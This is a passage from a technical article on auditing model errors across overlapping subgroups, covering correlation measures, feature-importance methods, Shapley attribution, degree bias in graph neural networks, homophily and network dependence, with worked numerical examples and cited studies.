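| Few contacts | 40% | 20% |
| Low income | 20% | 40% |
| Each adds 10 points | 30% | 30% |
| Only the combination | 20% | 20% |
| Either one is enough | 40% | 40% |

The other 880 people have the same error rates in every row, 40% for those with both attributes and 20% for those with neither.

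Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the variance inflation factor, which for two groups is 1/(1 − φ²). Here it is about 2, so the auditor needs roughly twice as many people to estimate the income gap as precisely as with unrelated groups. With 1,000 people, the margin of error for the income gap is about 6 points before the adjustment and more than 8 after. The factor rises to about 5 when φ is 0.9 and about 50 when φ is 0.99.

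### What the membership correlation matrix leaves out

A membership correlation matrix warns the auditor about pairs of groups like these, but phi has a ceiling when the groups differ in size. If the smaller group has a share p of the population and the larger one a share q, the highest possible value is

maximum φ = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

For a group of 15% inside a group of 40%, this is √(0.09 / 0.34) = 0.51, which might look like only moderate overlap.

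Two other measures help. Jaccard similarity is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. *EsmamDS* (2021), which presents a method for finding groups of patients with unusual survival, instead divides the number in both groups by the size of the smaller group. Here are the three measures for several pairs of groups in a population of 1,000:

| Pair of groups | Phi | Jaccard | Shared members / smaller group |
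|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with low income and 300 with few contacts | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 150 people, all inside a group of 400 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 150 people and 400 others | −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Two unrelated groups of 600 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Only phi accounts for the overlap expected by chance, which is why it is zero in the last row. The reader needs the last column to see that one group contains the other. The four cell counts behind each pair are more useful than any of these measures because they also show how many people an adjusted comparison would depend on.

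A matrix of pairwise correlations can also miss overlap among three groups. Suppose groups A and B each contain half of 1,000 people and are unrelated, so 250 people belong to both. If group C is everyone in exactly one of A and B, nobody belongs to all three groups, but if C is everyone in both or neither, 250 people do. The pairwise correlations are all zero in both cases, so the auditor has to count the people in each combination of groups to tell the cases apart. An UpSet plot makes this easier by listing the combinations and showing the count for each.

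But the number of combinations doubles with every attribute, so the seven groups in the Notre Dame audit would give 128 combinations for about 200 students. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a way to train fairer models that considers only the groups defined by a single attribute and the combinations above a minimum size. They prove a limit on how far the unfairness measured in a sample can exceed the unfairness in the whole population. Going from 10 groups to 100 raises this limit by a factor of at most about 1.4, whereas reducing the smallest group from 400 people to 100 roughly doubles it. An audit can therefore include many overlapping groups without raising the limit much, provided the groups are large.

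### Regression on all memberships at once

With more than two attributes, auditors usually replace the comparison within cells with a regression. It looks for the numbers that best predict the error indicator from all the memberships together:

predicted error rate = b₀ + b₁ × (low income) + b₂ × (few contacts)

Each membership is 1 or 0. In the example, the regression gives 20% for b₀, zero for b₁ and 20 points for b₂. The auditor can also calculate these gaps without the individual records. For two groups of equal size, the formula is

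adjusted income gap = (income gap − φ × contacts gap) / (1 − φ²) = (14.3 − 0.714 × 20) / 0.49 = 0

Swapping the two gaps gives 20 points for contacts. The same calculation can be done for more groups, given the size of each group, the overall error rate and a matrix that includes the error indicator. Stępień and colleagues include their model's performance in their matrix, so a reader could adjust the seven groups for one another, but only with all six questions pooled.

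This regression assumes that the attributes' effects add up. Suppose only the combination matters, so the error rate is 40% for the 240 people with both attributes and 20% for everyone else. The regression then assigns 9.3 percentage points to each attribute and predicts an error rate of about 29% for people with just one of them, whose actual rate is 20%. Adding a term for people with both attributes fixes this, but it requires enough people with every combination of attributes.

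If the two groups contained exactly the same people, any two coefficients that add up to 20 points would fit equally well, and the pair reported would depend on the software. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that estimating the importance of a single variable among perfectly correlated ones "should be an impossible inferential task". An infinitely wide confidence interval is therefore appropriate.

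### Leaving an attribute out

Another approach is to measure how much worse the predictions become without an attribute. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, study a method of this kind called LOCO (leave out covariates). It removes an attribute, fits the prediction again and compares the average squared errors:

| Attributes used to predict the error indicator | Average squared error |
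|---|---|
| Both | 0.184 |
| Contacts only | 0.184 |
| Income only | 0.188 |
| Neither | 0.192 |

Leaving out income does not worsen the predictions of the model's errors. Leaving out contacts worsens them by 0.004, half as much as leaving out both, because income partly replaces contacts. If the two attributes were exact copies, either could fully replace the other, so LOCO would be zero for both even if together they accounted for every predictable error. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion.

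Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the increase in error from leaving an attribute out by the part of that attribute's variance that the other attributes can't predict. In the example, this gives 0.04 for contacts, which is the square of the true gap of 0.20 and doesn't depend on the overlap. But the divisor approaches zero as the two groups become more alike. They also examine methods that remove the effect of correlation altogether, and call this "a Faustian bargain" because it creates other kinds of bias, particularly where data are sparse.

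### Sharing a subgroup's divergence

A subgroup's divergence is its error rate minus the overall rate. Pastor and colleagues divide this divergence among the conditions that define the subgroup using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. They add the conditions one at a time, record how much each changes the divergence, and average each condition's changes over every possible order.

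For people with both a low income and few contacts, the divergence is 40 − 26 = 14 points. Low income alone has a divergence of 10 points, and few contacts alone has 14:

| Order | Credit to low income | Credit to few contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, then few contacts | 10 | 4 |
| Few contacts, then low income | 0 | 14 |
| Average | 5 | 9 |

Low income receives 5 of the 14 points, even though it makes no difference once the auditor knows how many contacts a person has. If the two attributes were exact copies of each other, each would receive 7.

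Pastor and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS risk score's false positives among men under 25 with more than three earlier offences, where the divergence was 59.4 points. The method attributed similar shares of the divergence to age and earlier offences, and only a small share to being male. The divergence is already 52.7 points for everyone under 25 with more than three earlier offences, which supports the small share for being male.

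Some researchers see sharing credit as a strength. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote two papers that recommend Shapley values for correlated attributes. One paper does so because other measures would give zero credit to two attributes that both predict the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that sharing doesn't remove the distortion. If ten attributes are exact copies and only one affects the outcome, each receives a tenth of the credit, so the one that matters looks unimportant and no more important than the other nine.

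The disagreement is partly about what importance means. An auditor who wants to know which attributes contain information about the errors can accept a score that credits both copies, but one who is deciding which attribute to keep in the report needs a score that doesn't reward redundant attributes. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves a similar result for whole AI models. A model can still have a positive Shapley value when a mixture of other models could replace it exactly, because the method divides credit among models without testing whether any are redundant.

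### Importance scores from an error predictor

Gini importance, which Stępień and colleagues used to rank attributes, depends on how the trees choose their splits. In the example, splitting all 1,000 people by contacts reduces impurity by 0.0168, and splitting them by income reduces it by 0.0086. Splitting by income after contacts reduces it no further, but splitting by contacts after income reduces it by another 0.0082.

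If both attributes are available for each tree's first split, every tree splits on contacts first, and income gets an importance of zero. If only one attribute, picked at random, is available for that split, half the trees split on income first, and income gets about a quarter of the total importance. An auditor could therefore get either result from the same data by changing one random forest setting.

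*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes a more extreme case, in which one attribute predicts the outcome perfectly and another is a slightly noisy copy of it. The two have nearly the same importance if the attribute for each split is chosen at random. If each split instead uses the better of the two, the copy has no importance, although it predicts the outcome almost as well. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) calls this effect masking.

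Adding copies of an attribute can also lower its score. In one experiment in *Understanding Random Forests*, the task was to predict which digit a seven-segment display shows from which of its lights are on. The most informative light fell to last place in importance when the data contained five or more copies of it. In another experiment, the outcome depended on a combination of two attributes, neither of which was informative alone. Copying one of them raised the importance of the other.

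This matters when an auditor keeps only the highest-ranked attributes, as Stępień and colleagues did. If a questionnaire asks ten similar questions about one subject, each question may rank too low to keep, even though the subject as a whole predicts the errors well.

Permutation importance works with any kind of predictor. The auditor shuffles one attribute's values among the people and measures how much the predictor's error increases. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive a formula for two normally distributed attributes that each have a correlation of τ with the outcome and c with each other:

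importance = 2 × [τ / (1 + c)]²

If τ is 0.7, the importance of each attribute is 0.98 when they are unrelated and 0.27 when c is 0.9. In the second case, an unrelated third attribute whose correlation with the outcome is 0.4 would score 0.32 and rank above both. With five attributes that all have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the importance of each falls to 0.05.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) found the opposite distortion. The paper simulated an outcome that depended equally on five attributes, two of which were correlated at about 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above an attribute with a 20% larger effect. A linear regression ranked the attributes correctly.

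The results are compatible because the two papers hold different things constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each attribute's correlation with the outcome, so the attribute's own effect has to shrink as the overlap grows. Hooker and Mentch fix the effects themselves, and the distortion comes from shuffling, which creates rare or impossible combinations, such as pregnant men. The predictor has little or no data on such cases, so its predictions for them can be badly wrong.

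Shuffling the contacts column in the worked example has a milder version of this effect. The two cells that contain 120 real people would contain about 420 after the shuffle, so much of the score would depend on what the predictor had learned from those 120. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the attribute and retraining the model, or shuffling the attribute only among people who are similar in other ways. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend repeatedly removing the least important attribute and recalculating the scores. In their simulation, the two attributes most closely related to the outcome at first ranked below four weaker ones because they were near-copies of each other. After the procedure removed one of them, the other ranked first.

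Exact copies make the differences between all these methods easiest to see:

| Method | Result for low income in the example | Result if the two groups were identical |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 of 20 points | Any split that adds up to 20 points |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 for both |
| Shapley value | 5 of 14 points | Half each |
| Gini, trees choose the better attribute | 0% | Everything to whichever wins the tie |
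| Gini, random attribute | 25% | Half each |
| Permutation | 0 if the predictor ignores income | If it uses both equally, a quarter each of what one alone would score |

### Redundant and unique information

Information theory can describe the overlap more exactly. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) gives an example equivalent to guessing three coin tosses from two clues. Clue A contains the results of the first two tosses, and clue B contains the result of the second. Information about the first toss is unique to A, while information about the second is redundant because both clues contain it. Clue A also shows whether the third toss matches a fourth, and clue B also contains the result of the fourth. Information about the third toss is synergistic because only the two clues together reveal it. Each of these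 three kinds of information amounts to one bit, the information in one coin toss.

In the worked example, the number of contacts contains 0.030 bits of information about whether the model is wrong. About half of that is redundant, because income contains it too, and the other half is unique to contacts. Income has no unique information, and there is no synergy. The amounts are small because the errors are hard to predict even from both attributes together. In the first section's example of fairness gerrymandering, race and sex together contain 0.091 bits about the errors, all of it synergistic.

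*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (Mages and Rohner, 2024) divides inequality among attributes in a similar way. Mages and Rohner point out that this division shows how attributes such as region and industry interact, but not which region is worst off, so an auditor would still need each subgroup's error rate.

Dutta and colleagues also describe an admissions system that uses only one of two course grades, which are always identical. Nobody could tell from past decisions which grade it uses, but someone with access to the system could change each grade separately and see which affects the result. This test works only for attributes that are inputs to the audited model, and income and ethnicity were not inputs in the Notre Dame audit.

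### Lists that repeat the same people

Overlap also makes the results of a search hard to read. In the law school data that Pastor and colleagues analysed, these were the three subgroups whose first-year grades were furthest above average:

| Subgroup | Share of students | Difference from average grade |
|---|---|---|
| White women with high entrance scores and high college grades | 3% | +0.412 |
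| White students with high entrance scores and high college grades | 7% | +0.406 |
| White men with high entrance scores and high college grades | 4% | +0.403 |

This is really a single finding. The women and men together make up the 7%, and their results are almost the same.

*What makes my queries slow?* (2021), which searches for groups of slow database queries, removes such repetition with Jaccard similarity. The method keeps the highest-ranked subgroup, discards every other subgroup whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this with the remaining subgroups. The threshold is hard to choose because a high one leaves overlapping subgroups in the list and a low one can discard interesting ones. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove the low-income subgroup, while 0.7 would keep it. Because the method keeps whichever subgroup ranks higher, it would discard the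 few-contacts subgroup instead if the low-income subgroup happened to have a slightly higher error rate in the sample. An alternative in the same paper is to cluster the subgroups by similarity, so that the reader sees which belong together.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. For the law students, the Jaccard similarity between the women and the whole 7% is about 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the women and the whole group, then discard the men. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller group, as EsmamDS does, gives the women and the whole group a similarity of 1. The list would then contain the women and the men as separate findings and omit the broader group that includes both.

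Other methods take the subgroups already chosen into account when selecting the next one. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) gives less weight to cases that an earlier rule covers. Suppose that an error counts as half once a chosen rule covers it. Few contacts covers 120 errors, and low income covers 108, 96 of which few contacts also covers. After the auditor chooses few contacts, the weight of low income falls to 12 + 48 = 60, so an unrelated subgroup with 70 errors would come next.

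*Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) describes a stricter version, which removes everyone in the chosen subgroup and searches again. Without the 300 people with few contacts, the error rate is 20% at both income levels, so the search doesn't list low income. If the search had started with low income, few contacts would still show a gap of 20 points among the remaining 700 people, so the search would list both. The order therefore affects the result, but an attribute that really goes with the errors can still show a gap after the search removes the people who have a closely overlapping attribute.

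Other methods look for a good set of subgroups from the start. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) reviews several, including one that uses a measure of overlap to build the set. The tool in *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) lets the user choose the subgroups. It maps how they overlap and how much of the data they cover, and the user can change the ranking and edit the rules. In a study with 13 data scientists, participants found ways to select subgroups that were distinct and together covered most of the interesting outcomes.

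Before discarding a subgroup, an auditor should record which other subgroup it duplicates. Otherwise, readers who see only "few contacts" in the final list would not learn that 80% of those people also have a low income.

### Counting minority statuses

Some audits count how many minority groups each person belongs to, as Stępień and colleagues did. An error rate that rises with the count seems to show that disadvantages accumulate, but a single attribute can produce the same increase. In the worked example, the error rates by number of statuses are:

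| Number of statuses | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 128 | 20% |
| One | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Two | 240 | 96 | 40% |

The table shows the error rate rising by 10 points with each status, although contacts make a difference and income doesn't. The table would be the same if only income made a difference.

The effect also occurs with more groups. Suppose there are seven equally common statuses and only one affects the error rate, raising it from 20% to 40%. One in seven people with a single status would have that one, compared with five in seven people with five statuses. The error rate would therefore be 23% for people with one status and 34% for people with five.

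To find out whether each status adds to the error rate, the auditor has to group people with the same number of statuses by which ones they have. In the worked example, 120 people have one status. The 60 with few contacts have an error rate of 40%, and the 60 with low income have a rate of 20%. If each status had added 10 points, both rates would be 30%.

### When to report two attributes together

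Sometimes too few people have one attribute without the other to tell which attribute goes with the errors. Suppose that 290 of the 300 people with a low income also have few contacts, so 10 people have only a low income, and that another 10 have only few contacts. The income gap is 19 points, the contacts gap is 20, phi is 0.95, and the variance inflation factor is about 11. The auditor would expect 4 errors among the 10 people who have only few contacts and 2 among the 10 who have only a low income. But in about 22% of such samples, the low-income group would have at least as many errors as the few-contacts group. With 60 people in each group, this would happen about 1% of the time.

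With cells this small, the auditor should report the two attributes together rather than choose between them. The finding would be that the model makes errors on 39% of the people who have a low income, few contacts or both, that nearly all of these 310 people have both, and that the data can't show which attribute goes with the errors. The auditor should include the four cell counts so that readers can see why.

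A reasonable test is to calculate the adjusted gap for each attribute, with its margin of error. If both margins include zero but the two attributes together clearly predict the errors, the data support only the joint finding. Verdinelli and Wasserman's definition of LOCO also covers sets of attributes, so the auditor can leave out both and measure how much worse the predictions of the errors become. If the two attributes were exact copies, this measure would be 0.008 in the worked example for leaving out both, and zero for leaving out either one alone.

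The auditor may not know every attribute that picks out the same subgroup. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* proposes searching for them. After finding a subgroup, the method looks for a rule based on other attributes that selects nearly the same people. If "lives off campus" selects nearly the same people as "few contacts", naming only the number of contacts in the report would overstate what the data can show.

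More data can show which attribute goes with the errors, but only if it includes people who have one attribute without the other. Another 1,000 people drawn at random from the same population would add only about 20 such people. Recruiting 50 people with only the first attribute and 50 with only the second would bring each group to 60, as in the original example.

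## Number of connections as a predictor of error

In the previous section's worked example, the model was wrong twice as often about people with few contacts as about everyone else. Researchers have found similar gaps in real networks, where many models are less accurate for nodes with few connections (low degree).

Degree measures different things in different datasets. The Notre Dame phone records used by Nurek and colleagues list the sender, receiver and time of every contact, so a student's degree is the number of other students he or she was in touch with. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (Subramonian, Kang and Sun, 2024) describes several other networks and who is likely to have a low degree in each. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) turns a survey into a network by connecting each respondent to the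 answers he or she chose.

| Network | What a connection means | Likely to have a low degree |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | Two students were in touch | Students whose friends are not in the study |
| Citations | One paper cites the other | Less-cited papers |
| Collaborations | Two researchers wrote a paper together | Junior researchers |
| Online shopping | Customers often buy the two products together | New or niche products |
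| Websites | One page links to the other | Short or standalone pages |
| Surveys | A respondent chose an answer | People who answered few questions |

### How graph neural networks use connections

Most research on degree and error concerns graph neural networks (GNNs), which predict something about each node in a network, such as the topic of a paper. A GNN starts with a list of numbers describing each node, for instance by recording which words a paper contains. Each layer of the GNN combines a node's list with those of its neighbours, the nodes it is connected to. After two layers, the list also contains information from the neighbours' neighbours. The GNN predicts the answer from the final list, called the node's representation. It is trained on labelled nodes, for which the correct answers are provided.

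GNNs differ in how they combine the neighbours' lists. The simplest take a plain average. A graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each list by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, then adds the results, which gives larger totals to nodes with many neighbours. Attention networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour.

### Why few connections can raise the error rate

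An average of many neighbours is more stable than an average of a few. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) models the variance of a node's representation as one divided by its degree, so the standard deviation is one over the square root of the degree. The standard deviation is 1 for a node with one neighbour and 0.2 for a node with 25.

Suppose biology papers score 0 on average on some feature and physics papers score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both fields. A model averages the scores of a paper's neighbours and predicts "physics" if the result is above 0.5. If a biology paper is connected only to other biology papers, the model will misclassify it 31% of the time with one neighbour, 16% with four and 0.6% with 25.

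Low-degree nodes also have fewer labelled neighbours. In *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, among the first studies of the problem, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020) trained GCNs on three citation networks and a network from Reddit. The error rate fell sharply as degree rose from its lowest values, where most nodes are, and nodes with more connections were much more likely to have a labelled neighbour. The usual training set for Cora, one of the citation networks, contains 140 of its 2,708 papers, 20 from each of seven fields. If those 140 papers were a random sample, a paper with one connection would have a 5% chance of having a labelled neighbour, and a paper with 25 would have a 73% chance.

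A third possible reason is that high-degree nodes have more influence on training. Tang and colleagues derived that a node's influence in a GCN grows with the square root of its degree, so a node with 25 connections has five times the influence of a node with one. But their proof covers only an untrained GCN and assumes that a node's neighbours are close to a random sample. It also doesn't show how much of the final difference in error comes from influence.

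### A theory of degree bias and its tests

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers on the subject and collected 11 explanations, many of which had little testing and some of which contradicted each other. They then derived an upper limit on the probability that a model prefers a particular wrong answer to the right one:

probability of error ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = (average margin)² / variance of the margin

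The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The formula requires the average margin to be positive. If the average margin is twice its standard deviation, R is 4 and the error rate is at most 20%.

For a simplified GNN that takes plain averages, they found a minimum for R that rises with the margins that the node and its neighbourhood contribute, and falls as the sum of the collision probabilities grows. If two people start at a node and each take the same number of random steps along the graph's connections, the collision probability is the chance that they end at the same node. It is 1 for zero steps and 1 divided by the starting node's degree for one step.

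With a single layer, the sum is therefore 1 + 1 = 2 for a node with one neighbour and 1 + 1/25 = 1.04 for a node with 25. If the rest of the formula comes to 4, R is at least 4/2 = 2 for the first node and 4/1.04 = 3.85 for the second, so their error rates are at most 33% and 21%. Adding neighbours to the second node would barely lower the upper limit on its error rate, which can't fall below 20% because the node's own features also contribute variance that more neighbours don't average out.

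With two or more layers, the neighbours' own connections also matter. Suppose Anna and Ben each have four contacts. Each of Anna's contacts knows four further people, whom her other contacts don't know, while Ben and his contacts all know only each other. The two-step collision probability is 8% for Anna and 20% for Ben, because Ben's connections lead back to the same people. Subramonian and colleagues argue that this probability is more fundamental than degree.

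They proved that the upper limit on the probability of error tends to be lower for high-degree nodes. They describe this as a proof that the probability itself tends to be lower, which doesn't follow, because a node with a high limit can still have a low error rate. The proof also leaves out the non-linear steps that real GNNs use between layers.

Subramonian and colleagues trained three types of GNN on eight networks: two each of citations, collaborations, products and Wikipedia pages. The models generally had lower losses on high-degree nodes in the citation, collaboration and product networks, but not in the two Wikipedia networks, chameleon and squirrel.

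The theory and experiments together support five of the earlier explanations and cast doubt on three:

| Explanation | Papers proposing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low-degree nodes get too little information, or too much noise, from neighbours | 21 | Supported |
| High-degree nodes have more influence on training | 7 | Supported |
| High-degree nodes dominate more as the number of layers grows | 5 | Doubted |
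| High-degree nodes are more likely to have labelled neighbours | 3 | Supported |
| Representations of high-degree nodes are closer to what is typical of their class | 3 | Supported |
| High-degree nodes have more neighbours of their own class | 2 | Supported |
| GNNs cannot tell nodes with different degrees apart | 1 | Doubted |
| Representations of high-degree nodes vary more | 1 | Doubted |

They doubt the explanation about layers because the gap appeared with only three layers. The models also reached the highest training accuracy possible for this type of GNN, often close to 100%, so an inability to tell nodes apart is unlikely to be the cause. In GCNs, the representations of high-degree nodes vary more, but their average margin grows by about the same factor, so the extra variation doesn't cause more errors. GCNs also learned more slowly about low-degree nodes, which matters most when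 developers stop training early, as they might with a very large network.

### When neighbours are different

Averaging over neighbours helps only if the neighbours resemble the node. The tendency of similar people or things to be connected is called homophily, and a node's local homophily is the share of its neighbours in the same class. These are the error rates in the biology example if some of the paper's neighbours are physics papers:

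| Neighbours in the same field | Error rate with 1 neighbour | Error rate with 25 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 61% | 92% |

In the last row, more neighbours make the model more consistently wrong if it has learned to expect similar neighbours. If most nodes in a network had neighbours from the other field, a GNN could learn to predict that a node belongs to the opposite field from its neighbours.

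Subramonian and colleagues attribute the missing gap in the Wikipedia networks to low homophily, since the task is to predict a page's traffic and linked pages often have different amounts. In an appendix, they say that performance there was lower for high-degree nodes. But these two networks are weak evidence. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, explain that the original versions contained duplicate pages, so copies of the same page could be in both the training and test data. The corrected versions have 890 and 2,223 pages, while Subramonian and colleagues list 2,277 and 5,201, so they apparently used the originals.

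*Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, August 2026) reports a stronger test. Ness and colleagues first published their plan, then trained six GNNs and a model that ignores connections on five datasets. In the two datasets with high homophily, all the models did worse on nodes whose neighbours were mostly from other classes. The model that ignores connections did best on these nodes, which suggests that information from neighbours made the GNNs less accurate there. Ness and colleagues then rewired the networks without changing any node's degree and ran two of the trained GNNs on them. Both did better when nodes had more neighbours of their own class. Neighbours' classes therefore affect errors even when degree stays the same, though Ness and colleagues say more experiments are needed to separate the two effects fully.

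In *Glance for Context*, Loveland, Yang and Koutra (2025) compared degree and local homophily as ways of choosing which nodes to pass from a GNN to a large language model. On a citation network of medical papers, they chose 10% of the test papers and counted the wrong predictions the language model corrected, minus the correct ones it changed to wrong. The net gain per 100 papers was 4 when they chose the papers with the lowest degree, 6 when they chose at random and 29 when they chose those with the lowest local homophily. This measures where the language model is better than the GNN rather than where the GNN is wrong, but it suggests that degree alone can be a poor guide to the GNN's errors.

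However, calculating local homophily requires the true answers, which is a disadvantage in an audit. If a model predicts the most common class among a node's neighbours, the nodes with low local homophily are nearly the same as the nodes it gets wrong, so a large gap for them would be close to circular. Loveland and colleagues also tried an estimate based on predicted classes, which needs no true answers. It gave a net gain of 20 on the medical papers, but a net loss of 7 on Cora.

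Degree still predicts errors in some newer models. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) reports that a graph transformer, which doesn't depend only on direct neighbours, misclassified low-degree nodes more often in both product networks that Subramonian and colleagues used.

The errors of CoDiNG, an opinion model rather than a GNN, might follow the opposite pattern. CoDiNG changes a student's simulated opinion only when other students contact them, so it will mostly predict that students with few contacts keep the same opinion. Predicting no change was usually better than CoDiNG's own predictions, so students with few contacts might have a lower error rate.

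### How to audit by degree

A few hubs, people with very many connections, can dominate the ordinary correlation between degree and the error indicator. Suppose that 500 people have 2 connections and an error rate of 40%, 490 people have 10 connections and an error rate of 20%, and 10 hubs have 300 connections and an error rate of 40%. The correlation is −0.01, which suggests no relationship. Without the hubs, it is −0.22. Replacing each person's degree with its rank gives −0.21 with the hubs included.

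A single correlation also can't show a curve that falls and then rises, as in this example. It is better to sort people into bins by number of connections and plot the error rate in each. Bins that double in width, such as 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and 16 or more, show the most detail at low degrees, where theory and experiments both suggest the error rate changes fastest. People with no connections need their own bin. Each bin must also contain enough cases, which is why *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares only degrees from 0 to 7. If an auditor divided 200 students equally among five bins, an error rate of 40% in one bin would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so two or three bins would be more sensible.

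The curve needs intervals that show how much it would vary with a different sample of people. Published intervals often measure other sources of variation. Subramonian and colleagues' error bars show the variation between ten training runs on the same network. Those of Ness and colleagues also cover different splits into training and test data, but not the choice of network. Both sets of intervals could be narrow even if a bin's error rate depended on a few unusual nodes.

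An auditor can next check whether another measure of network position predicts the errors better than degree. Many of these measures correlate strongly with degree, so separate curves for each would look alike. The auditor can instead use the leave-out method from the previous section. If leaving out betweenness, for example, doesn't make the error predictions worse, degree is enough. The data of Stępień and colleagues would allow this comparison, since they include degree and about ten centrality measures for each student.

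The theory suggests more direct predictors of error than degree, such as the collision probability and the number of labelled neighbours. One paper that Subramonian and colleagues surveyed found that performance was more strongly associated with closeness to labelled nodes than with degree.

### What a low degree can mean

Degree counts only recorded connections. A student who mostly sees friends in person will have few contacts in phone records but isn't isolated. If the records miss half of all contacts at random, 31% of people with four real contacts will appear to have one or none. An audit can still find that the model does badly for people with few recorded contacts, since the model uses those contacts, but that finding doesn't show that the model does badly for lonely people.

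Degree can also differ between social groups even when their members are equally sociable. Suppose a hypothetical college has 160 students from a majority group and 40 from a minority. Any two students from the same group have a 10% chance of being in contact, and any two from different groups have a 2% chance. Majority students will have 16.7 contacts on average and minority students 7.1, because the minority students' own group is smaller. A gap in error by degree may then partly reflect a gap between the groups, or the reverse, so the auditor should adjust each for the other, as with income and contacts in the previous section.

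### People removed before the audit

Many datasets exclude people with little recorded activity. Suh and colleagues used survey data from OpinionQA, which began with 76,000 respondents. Following an earlier paper, they kept only the 19,000 who had answered at least 30 questions. An audit of the remaining data can't measure how well the model would work for the other 57,000.

The data on the remaining respondents also can't show much about the effect of degree, because most of them must have similar numbers of answers. They gave about 37 on average, not far above the minimum of 30. Having few answers could still affect accuracy a lot, since the model was 57.0% accurate for people with some recorded answers and 50.7% accurate for people with none.

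The filter may not have removed the least active people. OpinionQA combines 14 surveys with 500 questions in total, and only 284 questions remained after filtering. The filter removes a question only if everyone who answered it gave fewer than 30 answers. With so many respondents, this most likely happened because some surveys had fewer than 30 questions, which excluded even people who answered every question.

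Definitions and assumptions can also exclude people, and these exclusions are easier to overlook. Local homophily is undefined for a node without neighbours, and the theory of Subramonian and colleagues assumes that every node can reach every other. Auditors should report how many people each filter removed and, if the model can make predictions for those people, include them as a separate bin.

### Errors among connected people

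Ordinary significance tests assume that people's errors are independent, which is often false in a network. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (Lee and Ogburn, 2019) explains that connected people have similar data because similar people form ties and because people pass on opinions, habits and diseases. Models that use the network create further dependence between errors. If CoDiNG assigns a student the wrong opinion, it will pass that opinion on to the student's contacts in the simulation. GNNs can spread errors in a similar way, because neighbours' representations share much of the same information.

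The data therefore contain less information than data from the same number of independent people. Suppose that 200 students belong to 20 groups of ten friends, and the errors of any two friends have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the overall error rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what the usual formula for independent errors gives, so the 200 students provide about as much information as 71 independent students. For an error rate of 30%, the margin of error is 10.6 percentage points instead of 6.4.

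Dependence can also make degree appear linked to error when it is not. For example, students in one hall of residence might have many contacts and students in another might have few. If the model does worse in one hall for an unrelated reason, there is a 50% chance that it is the hall with few contacts. A test that treats the students as independent could then find a highly significant effect of degree, even though the two halls amount to only two observations. Lee and Ogburn show that this can happen whenever two unrelated variables cluster in the same parts of a network. They found signs of such dependence when they reanalysed several papers based on the Framingham Heart Study, whose participants made up almost a quarter of the town's population and included many relatives, friends and neighbours.

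If the data contain many separate networks, such as different schools, an auditor can resample whole networks to calculate the intervals. Intervals are harder to calculate for a single connected network. Dong, Zigler and Lee (2025), in *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables*, tested two corrections on simulated data. The first, pre-whitening, estimates how strongly each pair of people depend on each other and transforms both variables to remove that dependence. The second, a network autocorrelation model, includes the neighbours' outcomes in the regression. Both reduced false associations when their assumptions about how traits spread were right, but were sensitive to wrong assumptions. Adding more people from the same network may not solve the problem, because they can also create new links between people already in the study.

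## Errors question by question

Social ties are not the only reason why errors go together. If one question in a survey is hard to predict, a model will be wrong about many people who have nothing in common except that they answered it. Suppose a model predicts four people's answers to four questions and gets four of the 16 answers wrong. Its accuracy is 75%, but the errors could form very different patterns:

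| Unit of failure | Pattern of the four errors | What predicts them |
|---|---|---|
| The person | All four are about the same person | People's attributes |
| The question | All four are about the same question | Features of the question |
| The person–question pair | Each person has one error, on a different question | Only the combination of the two |

An error predictor that uses only people's attributes could find the first pattern but not the others. In the last pattern, every person and every question has an error rate of 25%, so comparing error rates by person or by question reveals nothing unusual. For example, a model might be wrong about religious students on euthanasia and about rich students on welfare. Stępień and colleagues allowed for such differences between questions by training a separate error predictor for each of their six questions.

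### How the mix of questions creates a gap

When people answer different questions, an audit that pools all the answers can find a gap that doesn't exist on any question. Here the model is wrong about 20% of the answers to question 1 and 60% of the answers to question 2, whoever gives them:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 answers, 16 errors (20%) | 20 answers, 12 errors (60%) | 100 answers, 28 errors (28%) |
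| Group B | 20 answers, 4 errors (20%) | 80 answers, 48 errors (60%) | 100 answers, 52 errors (52%) |

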